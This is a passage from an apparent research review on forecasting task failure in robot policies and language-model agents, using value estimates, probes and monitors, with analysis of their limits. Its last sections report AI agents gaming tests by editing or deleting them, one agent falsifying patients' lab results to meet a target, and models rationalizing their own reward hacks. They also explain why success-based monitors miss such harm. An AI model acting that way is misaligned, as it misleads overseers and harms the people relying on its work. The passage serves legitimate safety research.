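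Part of this correlation is automatic, because the Brier score depends on how well a predictor separates successes from failures as well as on its calibration. Improving one measure can also worsen the other. Temporal-difference training improved the feedforward predictor's Brier score on unseen tasks in five of six cases but lowered its AUROC in all six. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the temporal-difference predictors for the Brier score and the original *SAFE* predictors for AUROC, which gave each method an advantage on the measure it was tuned for.

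Some trained predictors had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the average success rate. Half of the Franka runs succeeded, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. On unseen Franka tasks, the recurrent predictor trained on final outcomes scored worse, at 0.288, but temporal-difference training lowered this to 0.215. UniVLA succeeded in 90.6% of its runs, so always forecasting that rate would score about 0.085. The best trained predictor scored 0.100 on UniVLA's unseen tasks. An operator who read its output as a probability would have been better off using the average success rate, although that rate can't be used to tell which run is about to fail.

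### Detectors that don't forecast success

Collecting failures to train a value estimate is worth the trouble only if the estimate beats detectors that need none. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built such a detector from two signals. The first is the distance between the policy's current last-layer activations and those on its training data, which is large when the situation is unfamiliar. The second is how much consecutive plans differ. These policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble. The detector raises an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold. Computing the signals lengthens each planning step by at most about 2%.

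The researchers tested the detector on six physical tasks with about 80 runs per policy. They used 20 successful runs to set each signal's threshold, aiming for false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The table shows the results for the policy π0.5 on five of the tasks.

| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Drawer | 69% | 67% | 52% |
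| Kitchen | 89% | 88% | 95% |
| Stack T | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixer | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The false alarm rate on the drawer task was 33%, far above the target, while the alarm on the mixer task missed two-thirds of failures. Twenty runs are too few to set a stable threshold. At a 5% limit, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest peak in those 20 runs, so one odd run can make the alarm much less sensitive. Using two signals also adds their false alarms together.

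The positive predictive values would be much lower for a more reliable robot. If only 5% of runs failed, and sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the blocks task, about 24% of alarms would be correct.

Neither signal responds when a robot makes a mistake in familiar surroundings and sticks to its plan. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that confidently stops or ignores part of its instruction. A value estimate could catch such failures if its training included similar ones.

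Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, more directly compared *SAFE* with a similar measure of unusual features and with their own detector. They gave the unusual-features measure examples of failure too, so all the methods used failed runs. Training their detector pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs. It then finds the sharpest rise in each failed run and pushes the scores after it above those before it. The resulting score isn't meant to be a probability of failure. The table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks.

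| Policy and setting | Unusual features | *SAFE*, recurrent | *SAFE*, feedforward | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, physical arm with cubes | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, physical arm in a kitchen | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

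Every method in the table used failed runs, so the results don't show whether collecting failures helps. They do suggest that forecasting the final outcome is not the best way to use those failures. The recurrent version of *SAFE*, the closest of these methods to a value estimate, did worse than the feedforward version in every row and worse than the unusual-features measure in three. The comparison doesn't include temporal-difference training, which might have narrowed the gap. The unusual-features measure was also tested without Seligmann and colleagues' second signal and position-by-position statistics, which had improved detection on most of their tasks. Nobody has yet compared the full version of that measure with a good value estimate on the same runs.

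### Has the failure already begun?

Forecasting a failure is a different task from detecting one in progress. Suppose a robot reaches for a mug normally, misses it, and spends the rest of the run grasping at air. *SAFE* trains on the label "failed" for every step of that run, including the normal reach. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) call this label noise, because it teaches the detector that ordinary movements are failures.

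The same labels are correct on average when used for forecasting. If 30% of runs with a normal-looking reach eventually fail, the labels average 0.3 at that stage, which is the right forecast. But with only a few hundred runs, a network may learn features of the reach that preceded failures only by chance. Labels that mark when the failure began avoid this problem, but the network can no longer learn from them about risks that exist before anything has gone wrong.

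Ma and colleagues inspected simulated runs frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To save labor, their method first trains a detector on automatic signals, such as disagreement between plans and unusually small or large movements. A person then labels the runs on which this detector is most uncertain. The detector needed these labels for only 15% of the runs on its training tasks.

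For π0, this raised AUROC for whole runs on unseen tasks from 0.68, the score of the better version of *SAFE*, to 0.82. AUROC for single moments, which compares moments after the failure began with normal ones, rose from 0.77 to 0.91. The improvement was smaller for π0-FAST, and for OpenVLA both methods performed close to chance on whole runs. All the *SAFE* results here come from training on three tasks, compared with seven in the LIBERO tests of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable.

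The automatic signals alone did badly on π0, with an AUROC of about 0.30 for whole runs on unseen tasks. An AUROC below 0.5 means failed runs tended to look safer than successful ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its successive plans agree. π0-FAST more often moves erratically, which produces the expected disagreement, and OpenVLA tends to freeze. An alarm based on erratic movement can therefore fail on one policy even if it works well on another.

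### How early the alarms come

At its most accurate threshold, Ma and colleagues' detector raised the alarm, on average, slightly before a person saw the failure begin. Park and colleagues' alarms also came, on average, close to the start of the failure, which GPT-5.2 marked from video. Individual alarms can still be late. Seligmann and colleagues combine two signals, unusual features and disagreement between plans. Unusual features tend to give the earlier warning. Disagreement counts only if it persists for a while, because a robot sometimes changes its plan for good reasons.

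One run recorded by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues shows how a value estimate behaves when a robot errs and recovers. The robot had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. The predicted risk rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck trying to drop the first can, and fell around step 275, after it had recovered. The risk rose again at step 336 as the robot reached for the second can, because a grasp can fail. The run succeeded, but an alarm with a low threshold would have stopped it. A person watching the predicted risk might have waited.

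All the predictors in that study reliably detected robots that were stuck or rocking slowly back and forth. These failures are also the easiest to warn about in time, since the robot may continue for hundreds of steps before the time limit. In these cases, an alarm does more to save time than to prevent harm. When a glass slips from the gripper, there is only a fraction of a second to react, and a benchmark that counts mainly unfinished tasks provides little evidence of whether an alarm would be fast enough for such failures.

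Thresholds also become less reliable on new tasks. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set thresholds using successful runs on seen tasks, false alarm rates on unseen tasks differed from the chosen limit, most in LIBERO. Predictors based on action probabilities were more reliable than those based on internal features. Park and colleagues chose false alarm limits of 15% to 25% for their main results. At 20%, a robot that does its task correctly 100 times a day would be stopped unnecessarily about 20 times.

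### Policies that already have a value function

All of these tests added a detector to a finished policy. Some newer robot systems already have a value function from their own training, including Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model that learns from experience. Such a function could provide an alarm without a separate detector if the developer kept it running during deployment. It would also have learned from the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, which are missing when a policy is trained only on good demonstrations. How well it separates failing from successful runs would have to be measured as it was for the added detectors, on tasks and data splits not used to train it.

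A value estimate can also improve the robot's choices directly. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten possible actions at each step, simulated the result of each, and had OpenVLA take the one with the highest predicted success. On three unseen tasks, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points to 55%. Choosing actions with a predictor trained on final outcomes gave 50%. The method has to simulate one step ahead, which a physical robot can't do without a good enough world model. Because of the selection effect, a robot that chooses its actions this way needs a second predictor for the alarm, preferably one trained on different runs.

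## Do language models register that a task is going wrong?

Language models have internal signals related to their chances of success, and a simple probe can read them. Many tests of these signals can't show whether a probe has detected a failing run or only a difficult task. When researchers compared attempts at the same task by the same model, early warnings were barely better than guessing. The warnings improved later in a run and were better for weak models than for strong ones.

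### A direction that tracks progress

Jiang and colleagues, whose value axis appeared earlier as an example of a forecast that training can distort, found the axis with a guessing game. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. At some point the player works out the rule and follows it from then on. The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B and looked at the first new paragraph after the discovery. They computed

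value axis = average over conversations of (mean activation after the rule is met − mean activation before it)

The value axis comes from comparing a model's activations on the words before and after a text meets a rule, such as including a dash. A text's value score measures how closely its activations point along this axis. On 25 held-out rules, the score separated the words after the rule was met from the words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. But the words after the rule was met also come later in the paragraph, so this test alone can't rule out that the axis partly tracks position.

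Tests in other settings are more informative. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the score was lower in attempts where the model corrected itself with words like "Wait", and it dropped sharply just before the correction. The researchers also asked the model 100 times per problem whether its answer was correct. The score just before the reply separated problems where the model mostly said yes from those where it mostly said no, with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures how well the score matches the model's own opinion, so a high score on a confidently wrong answer counts as a success for the axis.

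On 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to score higher than corrupted ones. Shuffling the lines lowered the score most, by about one standard deviation. Shortening all variable names to single letters lowered it by 0.69, more than logical bugs or syntax errors did. A program with short variable names normally still works, so the score partly reflects how the code looks.

The researchers then added the axis to the model's activations while it was working, a technique called steering. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to judge a half-finished solution correct and less likely to correct itself. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, steering towards high value made the model say yes less often, so it hadn't simply become more agreeable. These results show that the axis influences the model's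 behavior, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. An inflated value signal can therefore prevent a warning and may also make the model check its work less.

Training can accidentally inflate the signal, as it did in copies of the model that learned to prefer an arbitrary word. The effect carried over to ordinary sentences, where the preferred word's value rose roughly 25 times as much as the value of control words. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer and more heavily commented code when told to use it.

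Other kinds of training also changed the score. Fine-tuning on the answers to one benchmark raised the scores of correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not from a different one. Among ordinary chat prompts, politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, had some of the lowest scores. The researchers also studied a larger model, with 49 billion parameters, that an earlier project had trained to recognize tests. Its scores for coding questions were about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the system prompt suggested a test. In such a model, an alarm threshold set on test runs would cause extra false alarms in ordinary use.

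These experiments show that Qwen3-8B has an internal signal related to confidence. They don't measure how well the signal predicts which attempts will fail. The signal also tracks the model's progress towards its own goal, so it may not drop when the model does something harmful that helps it reach that goal.

### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model from which a probe could still forecast success. They trained a probe by temporal-difference learning, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The forecasts stayed about as accurate when the probe used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, where a neuron is one number in the layer's activations. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

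Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at about 75%. The researchers tested factual recall for only one layer, and zeroing its value neurons changed recall accuracy by less than four percentage points. They caution that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, in which case zeroing them could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

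The value neurons were modest predictors before the model began its answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four small models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the neurons on both benchmarks. A forecast made before the answer begins is also the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't identify which attempts will fail. At the end of the answer, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but question difficulty could still account for part of that.

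In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, another probe could not succeed just by recognizing difficult questions. They trained it to predict how much each paragraph of a solution raised or lowered the chance of success. Each model then wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the probe chose one. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. All four candidates continued the same solution, so the probe must have detected something about the reasoning itself. The researchers used the best layer for the probe, which may have inflated the result.

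### Probes that replace a critic in training

Choi and colleagues have already used their probe as a critic in training. The model makes two attempts at each prompt, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the probe's forecast from the other attempt's activations. If the forecast came from the same attempt, a promising attempt would get a higher forecast and so less credit for succeeding.

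On seven mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with the probe scored 50.1 with the exchange, compared with 40.7 for a version that made one attempt per prompt and used its own activations. PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3. On a wider set of 17 benchmarks, two models scored an average of 1.35 and 1.96 points higher when trained with the probe than when trained with a strong method that has no critic.

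The probe stayed accurate as the model changed, but the training algorithm also updated the probe at every step. An alarm built on a probe would likewise need new data after each model update. This probe estimates how difficult a prompt is, so its success doesn't show that activations reveal when an attempt is failing.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

That leaves open how much a forecast reveals about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two repair tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same coding agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once.

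Suppose a predictor ignores what happens during each run and assigns a 10% risk to every attempt at the easier task and 90% to every attempt at the harder one. There are ten failures and ten successes, so AUROC compares 100 pairs, each with one failure and one success.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points, counting a tie as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
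| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC, computed over all pairs, is 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50, because the predictor gives every attempt at a task the same score. It therefore wouldn't help an operator watching one of these runs decide whether to stop it.

The two measures are connected by

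pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% in this example but shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.07%. At that size, replacing pure guesswork within tasks with a perfect ranking would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. A pooled AUROC therefore says almost nothing about whether a monitor can recognize a failing run.

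Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed more than 160,000 recorded agent runs, mostly on programming tasks, in collections where the same model had attempted the same task several times. They built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often that model failed the task in its other attempts. On one large programming collection, the oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. Published failure predictors often report between 0.85 and 0.94, so a predictor that uses no information from the run itself can match them. A similar oracle had a median AUROC of 0.855 on simulated customer-service tasks, so the problem also occurs outside programming.

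The same pattern appears in mathematics. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Esfandyaridoulabi et al., 2026) found that hidden-state probes with strong results pooled across problems performed close to chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues' critic had the same weakness early in an answer.

### What the run itself reveals

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured what a monitor can learn from the run by training predictors on features such as error messages, repetition, the variety of tools used and the words in the text. The table shows results for a programming agent run with three Llama-3 models.

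| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No turns, only the failure rate of other attempts | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The signal was missing in 67,074 runs of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

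Monitors from other research groups did no better early on. The researchers rebuilt one called Automata and matched its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but after one turn the rebuilt version's within-task AUROC was 0.507. Another, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted. After one step, its versions had within-task AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52.

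Some published results also depend on information that no live monitor could have. Automata's original evaluation included a forecast after the first 25% of each run, but that point can't be identified until the run ends. The cutoff also reveals the run's total length, which helps to predict the outcome. When the forecast was made after a fixed number of turns instead, the AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

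A model's activations might contain warnings that its visible behavior doesn't. One study tested this by fitting linear probes to four layers of two open models after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Each model attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The average within-task AUROCs were 0.509 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance. The method itself worked, since the same kind of probe found a deliberately planted outcome signal every time and identified almost perfectly which software project a task came from. For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a small effect such as 0.53. A more complex probe, or one that reads more than the last token of each turn, might do better.

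Failures were also harder to predict in more capable models. In a collection covering 17 models, the rank correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Among the Llama-3 models after ten turns, it was 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest. These models differ in more than capability, so the researchers don't treat the relationship as causal. One possible explanation is that weak agents fail visibly, by looping or repeating errors, while strong agents more often submit a plausible but wrong repair. If the pattern continues, monitors tested on small models will seem more accurate than they would be on the models most companies use.

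### When stopping a run early pays

A weak signal can still be useful if acting on it takes few resources. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks each strategy solved. One strategy chose which task to attempt next based on another model's success rates and the average number of tokens each task used. Another took the tasks in turn and stopped a run after five turns if it looked likely to fail.

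Choosing which tasks to work on helped much more than stopping runs early. On 250 tasks, the strategy that only stopped runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the one that chose tasks, depending on the budget. It also did no better than taking the tasks in turn and letting every run finish. When the monitor was added to the task-choosing strategy, it solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

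The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality to find how good one must be to help. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs after five turns helped once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, it had to reach about 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that made most of its mistakes on difficult tasks needed between 0.90 and a perfect 1.00. In the runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. A likely reason is that small budgets are already used on the easiest tasks, where few runs fail and stopping early saves little.

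These thresholds are for solving as many tasks as possible with a limited number of tokens. They would be different for an operator who needs one particular task done and can't switch to an easier one. They would also be different if a failure could delete a customer's files, because the value of an alarm would then depend on how much damage could be prevented by intervening during the task.

### Why other systems report large savings

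Two other groups have reported that stopping runs early saves a lot of computation. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each of an agent's first six rounds and stopped the run if the predicted risk of failure was too high. They set the thresholds to let a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded continue. At best, this saved 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, while keeping about 90% of successes. The best saving on WebShop, a simulated online store, was 54.9%.

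In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for programming agents from a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads only the task description and the agent's last eight steps, so it also works on closed models. They trained it on runs of Qwen3.6-27B. With a target of stopping only 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5% of that model's failures and reduced token use by 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. On three other models, including the closed Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor reduced token use by between 14.6% and 16.0%.

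An operator can cut costs substantially without detecting any failing runs. In the Django example, never starting the harder task would avoid half of the runs and keep nine of the ten successes. If all runs cost the same, this would halve the total cost. But the agent would never solve the harder task, which it could have solved with enough attempts.

Task difficulty may account for part of the savings that Ruan and colleagues report. Their AUROCs compare runs across tasks, and for two of their models on TextCraft they were already 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. They found that activations gave better warnings than visible behavior, but their behavioral features covered things like token counts and error messages and left out the content of the task. Activations contain information about that content, so they may have given better warnings simply because they made difficult tasks easier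 to recognize.

Other results suggest that the probes also picked up something about the run itself. On WebShop with the smallest model, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Task difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this rise, because the task stays the same during a run, although the set of runs still in progress may have changed. The agents were small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. More than a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so the third round of a shopping task may correspond to a much later point in a programming task.

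Three features of Wang and colleagues' monitor should help it detect failing runs. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when the signal is weakest. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage, which taught it to detect differences other than the task's difficulty. It also learned to estimate how many of the repair's tests the agent's current code would pass.

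Their tests suggest that task difficulty still matters a lot. Without the agent's recent steps, the monitor caught 22.8% of failures at the 5% target, about three-quarters as many as the full version. Without the task description, it caught 26.3%, but the recent steps also reveal a lot about the task. When the researchers restarted correctly stopped runs from scratch, about 20% of the new attempts at one setting succeeded, while the same model solved 66.6% of all tasks. If the monitor had mainly caught unlucky runs of ordinary tasks, far more of the restarts should have succeeded.

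The conflicting results are therefore compatible if much of the token saving comes from abandoning difficult tasks, and the rest from late alarms or weak agents. Both groups recorded several attempts at each task, so they could check this directly by calculating within-task AUROC. The savings are real either way, but a company that wants to know whether a particular run is going wrong needs evidence that pooled results and token savings can't provide.

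### Finding the point where reasoning fails

A correct forecast of failure doesn't show what went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes could show this for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems. They restarted the models from many points in each wrong solution and measured how often the new continuations reached the right answer, which gave a direct but rough estimate of the true value at each point.

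They sorted the wrong solutions into three groups:

- The problem was beyond the model, because continuations almost never succeeded even from the start.
- One step ruined the solution. Continuations could still succeed before it but almost never did afterwards, so the step led into what was in practice a dead-end for that model.
- The solution was a near miss, and continuations could still succeed at every point tested.

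A probe trained to predict final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as the number of sentences with self-corrections, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The activations therefore added a little information beyond those text features.

The failures the probe missed were mostly the ones that another continuation couldn't fix. An alarm that sounded whenever the predicted chance of a correct answer was below 50% would miss 81% of the larger model's solutions that one step had ruined, compared with 47% of its near misses. The probe was still well calibrated overall, which is possible because wrong solutions were a minority. Raising the cut-off would catch more failures, but ruined solutions would still tend to get higher predictions than near misses.

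Another probe on the same activations, trained on the measured success rates of the continuations instead of final correctness alone, reversed that ranking. The two probes also differed in other design choices, so Subhnil and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the labels. The result gives anyone building an alarm a reason to test a probe separately on each kind of failure that matters.

No single probe found the ruinous step better than a rule that ignored the activations and always guessed a late step. The rule did fairly well because the ruinous step usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through a solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat the rule in any of ten training runs, although it had access to the whole finished solution. Averaging several such probes beat the rule in one of two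 versions. The labels came from as few as four continuations at each point, and some activations came from slightly too early in the text, so better data might still reveal a usable signal.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to monitor a model is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. This requires no access to activations, and steering along the value axis changes the model's stated confidence, so the answer is at least connected to an internal signal. That connection also makes stated confidence a poor independent check, because if training inflates the internal signal, stated confidence may rise with it.

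The small models studied so far have been poor at estimating whether their own answers are correct. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, confidence stated before answering averaged an AUROC of 0.52, against 0.67 for value neurons. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.69 for one model on mathematics to 0.29 for another on science questions, where higher confidence went with wrong answers. In their experiment with four candidate paragraphs, choosing by the model's own estimate of whether each was correct gave an accuracy of 67.3%, barely above the 66.1% for random choice.

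Reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even as the model's mathematics improved. A threshold on such a model's confidence would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because nearly every answer gets almost the same high confidence.

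The same researchers reduced the problem by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy was about as high as with ordinary GRPO. But part of the confidence reward depends on how many of the model's other answers to the same question were correct. Although this makes training more stable, it also teaches the model to report how difficult the question is, so the better calibration may not help an operator identify which attempt is failing.

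These experiments all used single answers to mathematics, science or programming questions. An agent that works for hours has more chances to notice its errors, but also to base later work on them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that agents underestimate how much of their budget a task will need, and they chose an external monitor partly for that reason.

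## Does a forecast of failure also catch harmful success?

A forecast of failure can warn of harm only if the harm also makes the task more likely to fail. If an agent can succeed by cheating or causing damage, an accurate forecast of success stays high or rises. Few studies directly test value estimates in such cases, and most of the available evidence concerns related signals. Predictors trained on harm itself can cover these cases, but they depend on someone's definition of harm, and their first tests were small.

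### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The reward is 1 if the program's tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | The agent corrects the faulty calculation. | The agent deletes the test that exposes the bug, and the company keeps overcharging its customers. |
| **Tests fail** | The agent runs out of time and leaves the program as it was. | The agent erases the customer database while looking for the bug, and the program stops working. |

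An alarm based on predicted success covers only the bottom row, so it misses the deleted test. It may catch the erased database, but it will also go off when the agent harmlessly runs out of time.

Reward hacking is getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the designers measure success. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave commercial coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated. An agent can also do harm while genuinely succeeding, for instance by fixing a bug but emailing customer records to an outside contractor in the process.

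### Why a more accurate critic doesn't help

Suppose the coding agent is stuck, and the tests will pass 30% of the time if it continues honestly but 95% of the time if it deletes the failing test. If the agent almost never cheats, its value at this point is about 0.30, so an alarm set at a 50% chance of failure is already sounding. Deleting the test is the harmful step, but if the agent does it, the value rises to 0.95 and the alarm stops.

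The alarm may never sound for an agent that often cheats. If its policy deletes the test 80% of the time in this situation, the value before it acts is already 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82.

A value estimate predicts future reward, so an action can lower an accurate estimate only by lowering the expected reward. Harm that doesn't affect the reward leaves the estimate unchanged, and harm that helps to earn the reward raises it. Further training on the same reward makes the estimate more accurate, but doesn't add information about harm that the reward leaves out.

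The designers could subtract a penalty for deleting tests, but it would have to outweigh the gain of 0.65. If they detect only half the deletions, the penalty must exceed 1.3 for an accurate estimate to fall below 0.30. They would also have to anticipate each kind of harm, which a value-based alarm was supposed to make unnecessary.

A critic trained before the agent found the loophole may still be useful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that freezes a learned reward model and value function. It forecasts how training would continue with and without each new piece of experience, and discards the experience if including it would lower the value estimated by the frozen models. In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, this reduced reward hacking while the agents kept improving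 at the intended task. The method filters experience during training and doesn't monitor a finished agent. An operator could keep an old critic as an alarm, but its forecasts would become less reliable as the policy moved away from the behavior the critic was trained on.

### When the critic learns the wrong goal

A critic can miss a failure even if the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the coin-collecting game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

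They also examined the critic separately from the policy, comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An operator watching this estimate would have seen it rise as the agent passed the coin and neared the end of the level.

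The policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent moved through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's value was highest just before the wall. An alarm could respond to the drop in value past the wall, but the agent would have missed the coin long before then. This is the clearest evidence on how a critic behaves under goal misgeneralization, though it comes from one simple game.

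Other signals from inside the agent did poorly too. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a stronger agent for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take. The agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

To find out why, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, in which case no probe could use them to detect that the agent was ignoring it.

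### Could a language model recognize that it is cheating?

Language models learn from far more than a single reward, so a model may represent deleting a test as cheating even if training rewarded the deletion. A probe might find that representation.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 simulated office tasks, each in two versions, in which breaking a rule made it easier to reach a target. They found that models often recognize such violations afterwards. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 who didn't so that they would pass the screening. If the agent's chance of meeting its target had been forecast accurately, the forecast would have risen at that moment.

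The share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers then asked the 11 models that had committed violations to judge their own runs. The models rated between 61% and 96% of their violating runs as unethical. A panel of other language models had decided which runs counted as violations, and no human checked those decisions.

Training a model to cheat doesn't necessarily remove its ability to identify cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested a small coding model before and after training that led it to cheat. Both versions could identify the cheating tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when asked about its own behavior, the model tended to rationalize the tricks, and the training strengthened this tendency.

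These results make a probe for wrongdoing plausible, but they don't show that a value estimate would fall. A model can represent an act as wrong and also as likely to succeed. The agent in the clinical trial task described the high laboratory results as probable data entry errors while it was changing them, so the judgment it could make afterwards may not have been active at the time. Training can also raise the internal value of whatever it rewards, as Jiang and colleagues found for arbitrary words in their value axis experiments.

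### Signals inside models that cheat

The following studies measured what models predict a grader will accept, how early models can obtain the reward, or whether their activations resemble those of a cheating model. None tested a value estimate as an alarm for reward hacking.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came closest to testing this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the faulty tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. Two other language models scored the replies.

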